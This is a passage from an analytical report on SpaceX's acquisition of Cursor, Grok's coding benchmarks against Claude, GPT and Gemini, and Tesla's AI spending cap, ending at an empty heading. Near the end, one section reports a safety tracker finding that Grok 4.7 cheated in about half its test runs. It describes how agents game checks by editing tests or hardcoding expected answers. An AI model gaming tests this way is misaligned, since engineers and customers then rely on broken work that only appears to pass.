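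Public code is less useful for this because it mostly shows finished work, without the request behind it or the failed attempts. xAI's staff had blamed poor training data for Grok's weakness, so Cursor's records were close to what they lacked. According to Granda, Cursor had already trained its Composer model on its users' data. A version of Composer was built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, so much of Cursor's own contribution must have come in the later stages of training.

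The records are an imperfect guide to code quality. Programmers sometimes accept code that turns out to be wrong, or reject good code because they have changed their minds. A model rewarded for acceptance may learn to write code that merely looks right at a glance. Developers can reduce this problem by checking whether the code passed its tests or was still in the project a week later.

Many of the edits that Cursor's users accept also come from Claude, and Anthropic's terms forbid training a competing model on Claude's outputs. The users' own requests and corrections aren't Claude's outputs, but their employers may not want SpaceX to have those either.

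SpaceX evidently still wanted more data after buying Cursor. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* that the company had discussed buying customer records from defunct startups to train Grok. Customer records are different from coding sessions, so this doesn't mean that SpaceX was disappointed with Cursor's data.

SpaceX's interest in Cursor's data is hard to separate from its wish to fix Grok, because the data was a means of fixing it. Its interest in Cursor's users is more independent of Grok's lag, since even an excellent Grok would have needed a way to reach programmers who already had a favorite tool. Granda said Cursor had more than a million daily users, and SpaceX told investors that the partnership could put its models "more directly into developer workflows." Tunguz thought SpaceX was paying for distribution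 that it had failed to keep, since Grok's use on OpenRouter had collapsed.

### Did confidential data reach SpaceX?

In October, The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported that Cursor's engineers had found a possible problem while the company was developing Grok Bot, a personal AI agent. They found it in the weeks before SpaceX's AI unit introduced the agent in August, and staff looked into whether confidential data had gone to SpaceX for training.

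That Cursor's staff investigated doesn't prove that any data reached SpaceX, and any data that did may not have been code, because Grok Bot is a general assistant. But the timing made the question more serious. SpaceX had not yet completed the purchase, so Cursor would have been giving confidential material to a separate company.

The report also shows a weakness in the data motive. Cursor's records are valuable partly because businesses let it work on their private code. If those businesses suspect that their material ends up in Grok, they can restrict what Cursor keeps or switch to another editor, and SpaceX would lose some of the data it paid for.

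### A growth story for the listing

SpaceX told prospective shareholders that its potential markets were worth $28.5 trillion a year, including $22.7 trillion for business applications of AI. SpaceX's sales of AI to businesses were tiny, while Cursor had about $2 billion in annualized revenue in April. Soni and Sophia linked the purchase to this pitch, and Fortune wrote that Cursor "clearly plays a key role in the story SpaceX is telling" investors.

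The terms suited a company about to go public. The option let SpaceX announce the Cursor deal before the offering and pay for it afterward in publicly traded shares. The merger agreement also has separate provisions for a private and a public SpaceX, so the lawyers clearly had the listing in mind.

Other evidence counts against this motive. The Times was about to publish its own story, so SpaceX did not entirely choose the date of the announcement. Granda thought the deal would make the offering less attractive because it drew attention to how much money xAI was absorbing without catching up. Granda also expected the timing to let SpaceX leave details about Cursor out of its prospectus, but SpaceX disclosed the terms and some of Cursor's finances, including $2.7 billion in cash.

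SpaceX probably wanted a better story for investors, but it wanted one partly because Grok was weak. If businesses had been buying Grok for coding, SpaceX would have had its own growth to show them and much less need for Cursor's. The coding lag therefore contributed to every motive considered here, although Grok's poor sales also had other causes.

### Why Cursor agreed

The Decoder reported that Cursor openly said it entered the partnership because a shortage of chips had held back the training of Composer. When the purchase closed in August, Cursor again emphasized chips, promising models that would be stronger and cheaper to run.

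Cursor needed a strong model of its own because its main suppliers were also its competitors. Tunguz noted that Cursor relied on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for models, which squeezed its profit margins. Meanwhile, Claude Code was taking more and more of its customers. If Composer could do more of the work, Cursor would pay those companies less and depend on them less.

SpaceX also had chips to spare. In May it agreed to rent about 325,000 Nvidia chips to Anthropic, the leader in AI coding, for $1.25 billion a month. Meanwhile, it was lending chips to Cursor, which might help it catch up in coding.

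The terms protected Cursor well, and Granda called the company "the clear winner." Cursor gave up a $2 billion funding round, but it would receive $10 billion without giving up any shares if SpaceX decided against the merger. If competition authorities stopped the merger, it would get $4 billion.

Selling to SpaceX solved Cursor's shortage of chips but made its dependence on other companies' models riskier. Granda had warned in April that programmers liked Cursor because they could choose whichever model worked best, and that SpaceX might push them toward Grok. But the first big loss of choice came from OpenAI, which decided to stop supplying Cursor from November 12, according to a CNBC report cited by Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Cuts Cursor Off from its Models*. That left Cursor more reliant on Anthropic, whose coding tool had been taking Cursor's customers.

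## Did staff at Musk's companies later take up Grok?

Many Tesla staff still preferred Claude to Grok in early July 2026, more than two months after Bloomberg's report. Musk then asked them to use Grok when they could, but neither he nor Tesla has said how many did. No usage figures for SpaceX or its AI unit seem to have come out since April.

Tesla, which Musk also runs, is a separate company with its own shareholders, and its engineers don't make Grok. It doesn't seem to have been a large customer of xAI. Electrek reported that Tesla's expenses to xAI in 2025 were $4 million, under consulting and support agreements that may or may not have covered Grok. In the same year, xAI bought about $430 million of goods from Tesla, mostly batteries for its data centers.

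### Bottle Rocket and the $200 cap

In the first half of 2026, Tesla moved its staff's scattered use of AI onto an internal platform called Bottle Rocket. The platform offered models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Cursor, according to The Decoder's *Tesla caps employee AI spending at $200 per week*. From the spring, Tesla restricted access to other models on company laptops and networks. It also warned staff not to put confidential data into unapproved systems, according to Electrek's *Tesla caps employee AI spending at $200/week except for Grok*. Both outlets were summarizing an article by The Information.

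Tesla's engineers could therefore choose between Claude and Grok on one approved platform. That makes their choices easier to interpret than those of xAI's staff, who had lost official access to Claude in January.

Tesla encouraged heavy use at first. Some teams built dashboards that ranked employees by the number of tokens they used, and two people told The Information that software engineers often used thousands of dollars' worth a week. Some of that may have been waste, since engineers can raise their rank by giving an agent pointless work. In June, Tesla announced that employees would need approval to spend more than $200 a week, starting on July 6.

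Other companies also limited AI spending, so the limit alone doesn't suggest that Tesla was trying to help Grok. Uber had capped its staff at $1,500 a month after using up its 2026 AI budget by April. Tesla's cap was tighter, at about $870 a month. Electrek listed Meta, Amazon and Walmart among the companies that had introduced caps or pushed staff toward cheaper models.

But Tesla left test versions of xAI's products out of the tally. Developers often give test software away in return for feedback, so xAI may not have charged Tesla for these versions, leaving nothing to count. Electrek's explanation was harsher. It said Tesla was using an expense policy to steer its engineers toward products from Musk's other companies.

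The Information's two sources said the exemption covered only beta versions of Grok, but Electrek's retelling, *Musk tells Tesla staff to switch to Grok*, extended it to all of Grok. The difference mattered within days, because SpaceX's AI unit released Grok 4.5 to the public on July 8. If the exemption covered only betas, it applied to Grok 4.5 for only the first two days of the cap. Tesla may have continued to exempt Grok 4.5 anyway, or staff may have moved to a beta of the next model.

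### Claude's popularity at Tesla

Four people told The Information that Grok was not popular among Tesla's staff and that many used Claude instead. Musk had been trying for months to change this. Once his AI company was working closely with Cursor, he emailed all of Tesla to encourage staff to try Composer. Tesla's engineers also tested unreleased versions of Grok and Composer, and discussed their feedback in Tesla's internal chat channels with Andrew Milich, one of the two leaders xAI had hired from Cursor in March.

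This is better evidence than Bloomberg had in April. The number of sources is known, the staff had access to both models, and their chief executive wanted them to choose the one they were avoiding. The share of staff is still unknown, because "many" could mean a majority or a few hundred people. Electrek overstated the finding a few days later by writing that Tesla's engineers "broadly prefer" Claude. The four sources also spoke before Grok 4.5 came out, so they were mostly describing older models, though some engineers had already tried the new one.

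In December 2025, however, Musk claimed that Tesla's chip designers preferred Grok to Claude Opus. Blockchain.News' *Tesla Chip Design Team Chooses Grok Over Anthropic Opus* (2025) relayed the claim from a post by Sawyer Merritt, who comments on Tesla. Musk gave no numbers, and nobody from the chip team seems to have confirmed the claim publicly.

Both accounts could be true. Chip designers are a small group who do unusual work, while the four people were talking about Tesla's staff in general, seven months later, when both companies had newer models. If Musk was right about the designers, Grok may have been more useful for some specialized engineering than its coding scores suggest. That would matter at SpaceX, where Bloomberg's sources had complained about Grok for "technical work" as well as coding. But the only evidence for the claim about the designers is Musk's word, while the later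 account has four sources.

### Musk's July memo

On July 10, two days after the release of Grok 4.5, Musk sent Tesla's staff a memo telling them to switch to Grok "when possible" because its tokens cost less than its competitors'. He also asked engineers to email him their opinions of the model. The Information first reported the memo, and Electrek summarized it.

The next day Musk objected on X to reports that he had required Tesla and SpaceX to use Grok 4.5 exclusively. He said he had only asked them to try it and that staff should keep using other models where those worked better, according to Basenor's *Grok 4.5 Explained* (2026).

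Musk was partly denying something the better reports hadn't claimed, since "when possible" already left room for other models. But in the memo he was still asking for more than a trial. An engineer who tried Grok for an afternoon and then went back to Claude would have done what Musk described on Saturday but, if Grok could have done the work, ignored what he wrote on Friday. Employees who got both messages might reasonably have given more weight to the memo, since the head of the company had sent it to them.

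Musk also conceded on X that Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's leading model, was "definitely better than Grok 4.5," but added that "most tasks don't require Fable-level capability." So his case for Grok at Tesla was based on price, at least for the hardest work. He made a stronger claim to customers in a post quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), calling Grok 4.5 an "Opus-class model" that was faster, cheaper and used fewer tokens.

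### How far $200 goes

The cap gave individual engineers a reason to care what a model cost. For example, $200 buys 4 million output tokens (the tokens a model writes) at a hypothetical price of $50 per million, but about 33 million at $6 per million. Large price gaps between models were normal. In the spring, Claude Opus 4.6's output tokens cost about four times as much as Grok 4.20's. Wheatley (2026), in *SpaceXAI's newest AI model Grok 4.5 dramatically undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI*, reported that the new Grok was also much cheaper than its competitors.

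Engineers need finished tasks, though, and models differ in how many tokens they use to finish one. A model may produce longer reasoning, take more steps or repeat failed attempts. The table shows how this changes the value of the $200, counting only output tokens.

| Model | Output tokens per task | Cost per task | Tasks for $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 per million | 40,000 | $2.00 | 100 |
| $6 per million | 40,000 | $0.24 | 833 |
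| $6 per million | 200,000 | $1.20 | 167 |
| $6 per million | 400,000 | $2.40 | 83 |

The cheaper model stops saving money once it uses more than about 8.3 times as many tokens per task, which is the ratio of the two prices. Grok 4.3's high cost per task on Terminal-Bench showed that this can happen. Coding agents also read a lot of text, so input token prices can matter as much as output token prices.

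Grok 4.5 seems to have avoided this problem. On a leaderboard that Electrek reproduced, it cost about $0.13 per task, against $1.57 for Claude Fable 5, so $200 would pay for about 1,540 tasks with Grok and 127 with Fable. Real jobs at Tesla were probably much bigger, since an engineer would have to run well over a thousand leaderboard tasks a week to spend $2,000 on Fable. But if the ratio holds for larger jobs, Grok would still do about 12 times as many for the same money.

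Musk's argument also depends on engineers knowing which tasks are easy. They could avoid having to judge this by giving every task to Grok first and passing its failures to Fable. If Fable always succeeds and noticing a failure costs nothing, this saves money whenever Grok succeeds on more than about 8% of tasks (0.13 / 1.57 = 0.083), which would make Musk's advice clearly right.

But noticing a failure usually takes time. Suppose each failed attempt takes up three minutes of an engineer's time, which costs $5 at $100 an hour. Trying Grok first then saves money only if it succeeds on more than 78% of tasks ((0.13 + 5) / (1.57 + 5)). If a job costs ten times as much with either model and a failure still takes up three minutes, the threshold falls to about 30%. So Grok was a sensible first choice for large jobs with good automatic tests, where a failure is easy to see, but a poor one for small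 jobs in which a mistake might go unnoticed for a week.

Electrek accepted that Grok 4.5 was cheaper but objected that Musk wasn't leaving the decision to engineers, who had kept picking Claude when they could choose. It also argued that a company worried mainly about cost could run free-to-download models such as DeepSeek-V4 or GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. The company would have to buy or set aside that hardware and pay people to maintain it, so this isn't necessarily cheaper. The objection about choice is stronger, because Tesla's shareholders gain if its engineers use the best-value model, while Musk also gains through SpaceX if they use Grok.

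### Would more use of Grok mean that staff liked it?

A rise in Grok's use at Tesla after July 6 would be weak evidence of what its engineers preferred. For example, suppose an engineer has been giving Claude 200 jobs a week at $10 each, and the cap now covers only 20 of them. If the engineer gives the other 180 to an exempt version of Grok, Grok's share of the work would rise from zero to 90%, even though the engineer still thinks Claude is better.

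Continued use of Claude would be more informative, because it would now use up a limited budget. If engineers spent nearly all of the $200 on Claude and saved it for their hardest problems, that would show they thought it was worth rationing. Requests to exceed the limit would be informative for the same reason, though some engineers may not want to ask a manager for more money to spend on one of Musk's competitors.

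Staff opinions emailed to Musk would be weaker evidence. Engineers have reason to be tactful with a chief executive who also controls the company that makes Grok, and those who never tried the model had little to write about. The clearest evidence from Tesla is therefore still the account from before the cap, when price hardly affected individual engineers and official encouragement favored Musk's own products.

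It would be different if Grok's use stayed high after Tesla lifted the cap or gave staff the same allowance for every model. Some engineers who began using Grok to save money may have found it good enough, as Musk predicted. Tesla could check this in its own records, because it approved the models on Bottle Rocket and already tracked each employee's spending.

### SpaceX and its AI unit

On June 28, before Grok 4.5's public release, Musk wrote that the model was in private beta at SpaceX and Tesla, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). He also wrote that Grok Build, SpaceX's own coding harness, was becoming more effective. If he was right, SpaceX was also fixing the harness, the other possible cause of its engineers' reluctance to use Grok. But Musk didn't say how many people were in the test or what they used the model for.

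In August, SpaceX posted a video of a company-wide meeting at which Musk told employees they would "effectively be the parents of the AI" because the company planned to train Grok on their work (Fortune, 2026). He encouraged them to use the company's AI so they could help "make it better," according to Tech Brew. Musk would have had less reason to ask if nearly everyone at SpaceX already relied on Grok, but this is only a hint, since executives also promote products that their staff use every day.

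Neither SpaceX nor any news organization appears to have published figures on how many SpaceX engineers use Grok, how much they use it, or what share of their work still goes to Claude. The most recent direct account, from Bloomberg in April, had no figures either. There is also no report that SpaceX has a cap like Tesla's. Tesla's experience is not a reliable guide to SpaceX, because the two companies do different work and SpaceX's engineers now share an employer with the people who make Grok.

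Even less is known about the AI unit, where the use of Claude had been most striking. Its staff has changed a great deal, with departures in the spring and the arrival of Cursor's employees in August. Some of the "certain staffers" in Bloomberg's report may no longer work there. It isn't clear whether Anthropic has lifted its January block on the unit's engineers, so a fall in their use of Claude might only mean they couldn't get it.

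### Claude inside Grok Bot

The clearest sign of what SpaceX's AI unit thought of Claude in the autumn is Grok Bot, the unit's personal agent, which works on its own computer in the cloud and can browse websites, handle files and write code. On October 7, Musk promised to use the best model for each task, including Claude Opus 5.5. Constantin (2026) noted in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* that he didn't say which tasks would go to which model. The tasks for Midjourney and Suno are fairly obvious, since Midjourney makes images and Suno makes music. According to The Stochastic Parrot, Musk distinguished between simple and complex questions in a follow-up post but didn't name a supplier for either.

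xAI's *Frequently asked questions*, last updated on November 12, confirms part of this. Grok Bot chooses a model for each task, either one of SpaceX's own or one from an approved outside provider. The page names Claude Opus 5.5 as one option, but doesn't list the tasks that go to Claude or give their number.

Customers can't choose the model or see which one handled a request, and their bills record everything as Grok Bot usage. In October, The Stochastic Parrot found that the company's security page contradicted this by promising usage reports that show the model behind each request. If a business has blocked Claude in Cursor, that block doesn't apply to Grok Bot.

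Some press coverage said that Claude handled the coding and heavy reasoning, but The Stochastic Parrot found no company document confirming this. The customer, rather than Grok Bot, may choose the model that writes the code. HarryMunro asked on Cursor's user forum, in *Query about Grok Bot Cursor Agent Usage and Model Selection*, about the separate Cursor agents that Grok Bot starts when it has code to write. The reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, was that these agents use the default model in the customer's Cursor settings unless the customer names another. A customer whose default is Claude would therefore get code written by Claude.

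SpaceX decided to pay a competitor for work inside a Grok-branded product, which is good evidence that it thought Claude was better at some tasks. It had commercial reasons to use its own models if they were as good. But the decision doesn't show that SpaceX's engineers prefer Claude for their own work, since a company can sensibly buy another company's model for a tenth of its tasks and use its own for the rest.

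Grok Bot also makes any future figures on internal use harder to interpret. If SpaceX announced that 90% of its engineers used Grok Bot every week, Claude could still be doing some of their work, and the engineers might not know how much.

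## Has Grok caught up in coding since the deal?

Grok came close to catching up in the summer of 2026, then fell behind again because its competitors kept releasing better models while SpaceX did not. In July, Grok 4.5, the first model that SpaceX's AI unit trained with Cursor, was one point behind Claude on an independent coding index. Grok 4.7 followed in September and was still the newest generally available Grok at the start of December. By then, the best Claude and Gemini models were 13 and 17 points ahead of it on Cursor's own test.

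### Grok 4.5 and the data from Cursor

Grok 4.5 came out on July 8. Musk said it had 1.5 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), about three times as many as its predecessor. According to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 is now available!*, the two companies started from a newly pretrained model and continued training it on trillions of tokens of Cursor's data. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says that data includes existing software and the exchanges between developers and agents working on it.

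They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward when it succeeds. Engineers specified a problem and a way to check the answer, and large groups of AI agents built and tested the practice environment around it. Cursor wrote that many of the problems had to be too hard for even leading models to solve, because a model learns nothing from tasks it always solves. xAI's staff had blamed poor training data for Grok's weakness in the spring, so this work addressed the cause they had identified.

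It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from Cursor's data, because the model's size, pretraining and practice tasks all changed at once. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) reported a gain of 16 points over Grok 4.3 on its general index, which covers much more than coding. Cursor's records of programming sessions probably don't account for the whole gain.

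Grok 4.5 scored 66.7% on CursorBench, Cursor's in-house coding test, compared with 70.5% for Claude Fable 5. Cursor marked Grok's score with an asterisk and disclosed in a footnote that an old copy of Cursor's code had accidentally gone into the model's training, which gave it an advantage on the test. Cursor couldn't say how large the advantage was.

Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index combines three tests and runs the leading models in their makers' own harnesses, so it tests those models as an engineer would use them. Grok 4.5 scored 76 in SpaceX's harness, Grok Build, level with GPT-5.5 in Codex and a point below Fable 5 in Claude Code. It cost about $2.50 per task, against $5.07 for GPT-5.5 and $11.80 for Fable 5, partly because it used less than a third as many tokens as either. Nine days later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the lead with a score of 80 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

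Grok 4.5 did less well on harder tests. It solved 54% of DeepSWE, a set of real faults reported on the code-sharing site GitHub, while Fable 5 solved 70%. It scored 15.7% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, less than half of Fable 5's score. Osmani, a software engineer who tried the model, thought it was worth using for "fast, cost-sensitive, lower-stakes work," which fits both sets of results.

### Grok 4.6 learns from Grok 4.5

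Grok 4.6 arrived five weeks later, on August 12. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), the company gave it a longer round of supplementary training than Grok 4.5, with more engineering data and with technical material generated by other models. The company then had Grok 4.5 produce new worked examples for it to imitate, and used model-based checks to remove the bad ones. This is a form of distillation from the company's own previous model.

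The new model did better on every coding test that SpaceX published. It scored 65.9% on DeepSWE and 69.9% on CursorBench 3.2, where it was less than a point behind Fable 5. It reached 26% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, still eight points behind.

Independent testers broadly agreed. Artificial Analysis measured Grok at 88.4% on the older Terminal-Bench 2.1, in line with the leading models. The Ruby on Rails project (2026), which maintains a widely used framework for building websites, ran 17 models on 21 tasks, three times each. Grok 4.6 succeeded in 83% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 84% and Claude Fable 5.1, the newest Claude, in 92%. A Grok result this close to OpenAI's would have been surprising a year earlier.

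Grok 4.6 could be level on one version of Terminal-Bench and well behind on the next because the older version had become too easy. When every leading model solves nearly nine in ten tasks, the score can't show which is best at long, difficult ones.

### SpaceX's own data and the delay to Grok 4.7

In August, Musk predicted that Grok 4.7, the next release, would "exceed all current models" after more training on a large collection of SpaceX's data, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*. At the staff meeting where he called employees Grok's "parents," he said the company would train Grok on the "sum total" of its information. Hong (2026) noted in *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* that SpaceX had not publicly explained which categories of employee information this included.

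It isn't clear whether that data contributed much. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) credits a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning, weighted toward problems that take many hours, and doesn't mention SpaceX's internal records. Grok 4.7 improved by 11 points on EEBench, an electrical engineering test, scoring 64.0% to Fable 5.1's 56.4%. SpaceX's engineering records could have helped there, but so could the larger base model. The result makes it a little easier to believe Musk's old claim that Tesla's chip designers preferred Grok.

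Musk had promised Grok 4.7 for September 12, but it came out on September 21. According to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026), a Chinese report on Musk's posts, the penalty for long answers during reinforcement learning may have been too heavy. The model gave up early on difficult tasks and didn't check its work properly, which likely delayed the release.

For example, suppose a model earns 1 point for solving a task and loses 0.1 for every 10,000 tokens it writes. On a hard task that takes 80,000 tokens and has a 60% chance of success, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 points. If it quits after 5,000 tokens, it loses only 0.05, so training teaches it to quit. With a penalty of 0.02 per 10,000 tokens, persisting is worth 0.6 − 0.16 = 0.44 points and quitting is worth −0.01, so training teaches it to keep going. The lower penalty also makes the model write more.

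### How Grok 4.7 compared at launch

SpaceX published these coding scores with the release.

| Test | Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.6 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 | 46.3% | 40.4% | 51.8% | 41.7% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 71.0% | 65.2% | 70.0% | 72.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 38.0% | 20.3% | 57.9% | 37.3% |
| Effort setting | extra high (DeepSWE: high) | high | max | max |

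CursorBench takes its tasks from real Cursor sessions. Epoch AI describes the tasks as often vague and involving several files. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* gives two examples. In one, the user pastes in an error report with the single word "fix." In the other, the user blames the wrong part of the program, and the model has to detect the mistake. Cursor built the test because public benchmark scores had stopped matching what developers thought of new models.

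Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks in fields that include software, science, security and hardware, according to The Code. Grok 4.7's score is equivalent to solving about 25 of them, and Fable 5.1's to about 38. (Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* gives Grok 37.6% instead of 38.0%, a difference of about a quarter of one task.) This is the widest gap in the table, on the test with the longest jobs. Grok's score is 66% of Fable 5.1's. In the spring, on an easier version of the test, Grok solved between 60% and 70% as many tasks as the best Claude, so by this measure its relative performance is about the same.

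On DeepSWE, however, Grok 4.7 slightly beat Fable 5.1. By September, Grok had caught up at fixing well-described bugs in existing projects.

SpaceX owns Cursor, whose staff made CursorBench and also helped train Grok 4.7. That is a reason to treat the results with caution, particularly after the accident with Grok 4.5, because developers who know a test well can steer a model toward it without copying any of its tasks. But Cursor publishes results that put Grok well below its competitors, which it would be unlikely to do if it had designed the test to sell Grok.

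The effort settings matter more, because a higher setting lets a model think longer and take more steps, which usually raises both its score and its cost. The table compares Grok 4.7 at extra high effort with Grok 4.6 at high effort, so it overstates the progress between them. At high effort, Grok 4.7 scored 43.9% on CursorBench 4.0, according to Cursor, which is a gain of 3.5 points over Grok 4.6 rather than 5.9. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reported an average cost of $4.69 per task, which is also for high effort. At extra high effort, where Grok 4.7 reached its headline score of 46.3%, the average cost was $6.01 per task.

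SpaceX's choice of competitors also helped Grok. OpenAI had already introduced GPT-6 Astra, describing it in *GPT-6 Astra* as state of the art in software engineering. SpaceX compared Grok 4.7 with Astra on professional office work, where Grok did better, but used the older GPT-5.6 Sol in its coding comparison.

### The gap in December

Cursor has since revised its test again. These are selected results from Cursor's table for CursorBench 4.1 at the start of December.

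| Model and effort setting | Score | Cost per task | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon, extra high | 65.4% | $10.67 | 73 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 61.3% | $48.11 | 295 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 56.5% | $10.51 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 54.5% | $3.87 | 64 |
| Grok 4.7, extra high | 48.6% | $10.19 | 110 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, max | 48.4% | $1.14 | 166 |
| Grok 4.6, extra high | 44.3% | $5.26 | 62 |
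| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 40.9% | $7.60 | 100 |

Fable 5.2's top score is very expensive to reach, so comparing models at a similar cost is fairer. At a little over $10 per task, Fable 5.2 scores eight points higher than Grok 4.7, and Gemini 4 Neon scores 17 points higher than Grok 4.7.

The bigger change is in cost. Since July, the case for Grok had been that it could do most of what Claude could for much less money. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, now matches Grok 4.7's score at about a ninth of the cost, and Opus 5.5 beats Grok 4.7 by six points at less than half the cost. An engineer with a limited budget, like those at Tesla, would no longer save money on this kind of work by choosing Grok over Claude.

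OpenAI is almost certainly ahead of Grok as well, though Cursor's table includes no GPT-6 model, perhaps because OpenAI has stopped supplying Cursor. On a test of Kotlin programming (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 70.7% of tasks and the best Claude setup solved 75.3%. The top seven setups all used Claude or OpenAI models, though Grok may not have been tested. According to Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties with Fable 5.2 on the group's general index of benchmarks.

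Grok still seems to be around four months behind in coding. Grok 4.7 scored about the same on CursorBench 4.0 as Claude Opus 5 did at the same effort setting. Opus 5 was already out by August 12, so Grok 4.7 was at least 40 days behind when it was released in September. That looks like a large improvement on the five-month lag in the spring, but most of it has since disappeared because SpaceX has released nothing newer.

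The next model, Grok 4.8, is late. In June, Musk promised a new model trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year. On September 14, he said Grok 4.8 would have 2.5 trillion parameters, finish its main training that week and move on to reinforcement learning. He did not say it had reached that stage until November 10. He partly blamed the delay on a rewrite of the software for reinforcement learning and for running the model, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). On November 29, Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026) described the model as reportedly still in beta testing, with no price, benchmark result or release date.

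Grok 4.8 could still be good despite the delay. It is two thirds larger than Grok 4.5, and new software can make later models quicker to build. But it will have to compete with the models of December or January, which are much better than the ones Musk had in mind in September.

### Why an unchanged price doubled the bill

SpaceX advertised Grok 4.7 as having the same price and speed as Grok 4.6. The price and speed per token are the same, but Grok 4.7 uses more tokens to finish a task.

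On CursorBench 4.1 at extra high effort, Grok 4.7 scored 4.3 points higher than Grok 4.6 but cost 94% more per task ($10.19, up from $5.26).

Most of the extra cost came from reading. Grok 4.7 wrote about 90,000 tokens per task, which cost $0.54 at $6 per million, and the other $9.65 went to text the model read. At each step an agent rereads the session so far, including the files it has opened and the results of its commands. SpaceX charges less for text the model has recently read, but a job with 110 steps instead of 62 still involves far more rereading, and the session gets longer with each step.

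Some customers will pay $5 more for a better chance of finishing a job that would take an engineer a day. But the upgrade is a poor deal for easy tasks. At low effort, Grok 4.7 scored lower than Grok 4.6 (31.5% versus 33.1%) and cost more ($2.73 versus $1.76).

Artificial Analysis found a similar rise in costs one release earlier. Running its general index cost $0.31 per task with Grok 4.5 in July and $0.84 with Grok 4.6 in August, although the list prices for input and output hadn't changed. It seems to have adjusted the index between the two tests, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

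### An agent that cheats in half of its runs

In December, the security startup Gray Swan reported in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) how often AI agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios from its own safety tests. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of its runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. Of the models reported, only Google's small Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than Grok.

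This matters especially to programmers, because they often judge an agent's work by whether the tests pass. An agent that can't repair a payment calculation could change the test to expect the wrong total, or write code that returns the right answer only for the examples in the test. The tests would pass in both cases, and an engineer who relied on the result would discover the error later, perhaps from a customer.

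Checking for this can easily cost more than the tokens. At $100 an hour, six extra minutes of checking per finished job adds $10, about the total cost of running Grok 4.7 on a CursorBench task.

Tests like Gray Swan's usually give the agent an easy way to cheat, so Grok probably cheats much less often in ordinary work. But the other models were given similar opportunities, and the difference between 51% and 4% is too large to dismiss. SpaceX's training methods could be part of the explanation. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the check, and on very hard problems, cheating is more often the only thing that works. SpaceX says Grok 4.7 checks its own work more carefully than Grok 4.6. Even if that's true, it may not cheat less, since a model can also check carefully that its cheating worked.

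### Musk's forecasts

By July 2026, SpaceX had closed the coding gap on short, well-defined jobs but only narrowed it on harder ones. In March, xAI had aimed to close the gap by the middle of the year. Grok 4.5 came out on July 8 and was within a point of Claude on the Coding Agent Index, so by that measure xAI nearly met its target. But it was 16 points behind Fable 5 on DeepSWE, and Musk conceded that Fable was better.

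Musk's prediction that Grok 4.7 would beat every existing model was wrong by his own account. IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) reported that, a week before the release, he rated it about level with Claude Opus 5.0 and below 5.1. He expected to match GPT-6 Astra or Fable with Grok 4.9, two releases later. The benchmarks support his estimate for Grok 4.7, so he judged an almost finished model more accurately than one still in training.

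Musk also claimed third place for his company in September. That was defensible for AI in general, since Artificial Analysis had ranked it behind only OpenAI and Anthropic in July. In coding, Grok has since fallen to fourth at best, because Google is now far ahead of it on Cursor's test and OpenAI is presumably ahead too.

He promised that the company would "catch up this year," and less than four weeks of the year remain. To keep that promise, it would have to release a very good Grok 4.8 almost immediately.

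### Renting chips to competitors

While Grok was falling behind again, SpaceX was earning a great deal from the companies ahead of it. Anthropic is paying $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for the Colossus 1 data center, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company*. Google also rents capacity from SpaceX.

The effect on SpaceX's accounts was immediate. Fortune (2026) reported that AI revenue reached $2.6 billion in the second quarter, three times the first quarter's, while the segment's operating loss halved to $1.26 billion. One unnamed customer accounted for 19.5% of SpaceX's total revenue, and The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* suggested it was Anthropic. That customer brought in about $1.5 billion, or nearly 60% of the AI segment's revenue. Without it, the segment took in roughly $1.1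 billion, not much more than the first quarter's $818 million.

*'Sell compute because we can’t compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, SpaceX was making more than half of its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google. In August, Musk had said that AI revenue might exceed the company's other revenue as soon as September. If it did, that was mostly because of his competitors' spending.

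SpaceX's third-quarter filing also shows $608 million in revenue from Cursor. If that covers only the 48 days after the purchase closed, Cursor's annualized revenue was about $4.6 billion, more than twice its rate in April. SpaceX now has a large coding business, but Cursor's customers can choose Claude and other models as well as Grok, so this revenue is weak evidence of demand for Grok. Some of it also goes to Anthropic to pay for Claude.

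### The November cuts

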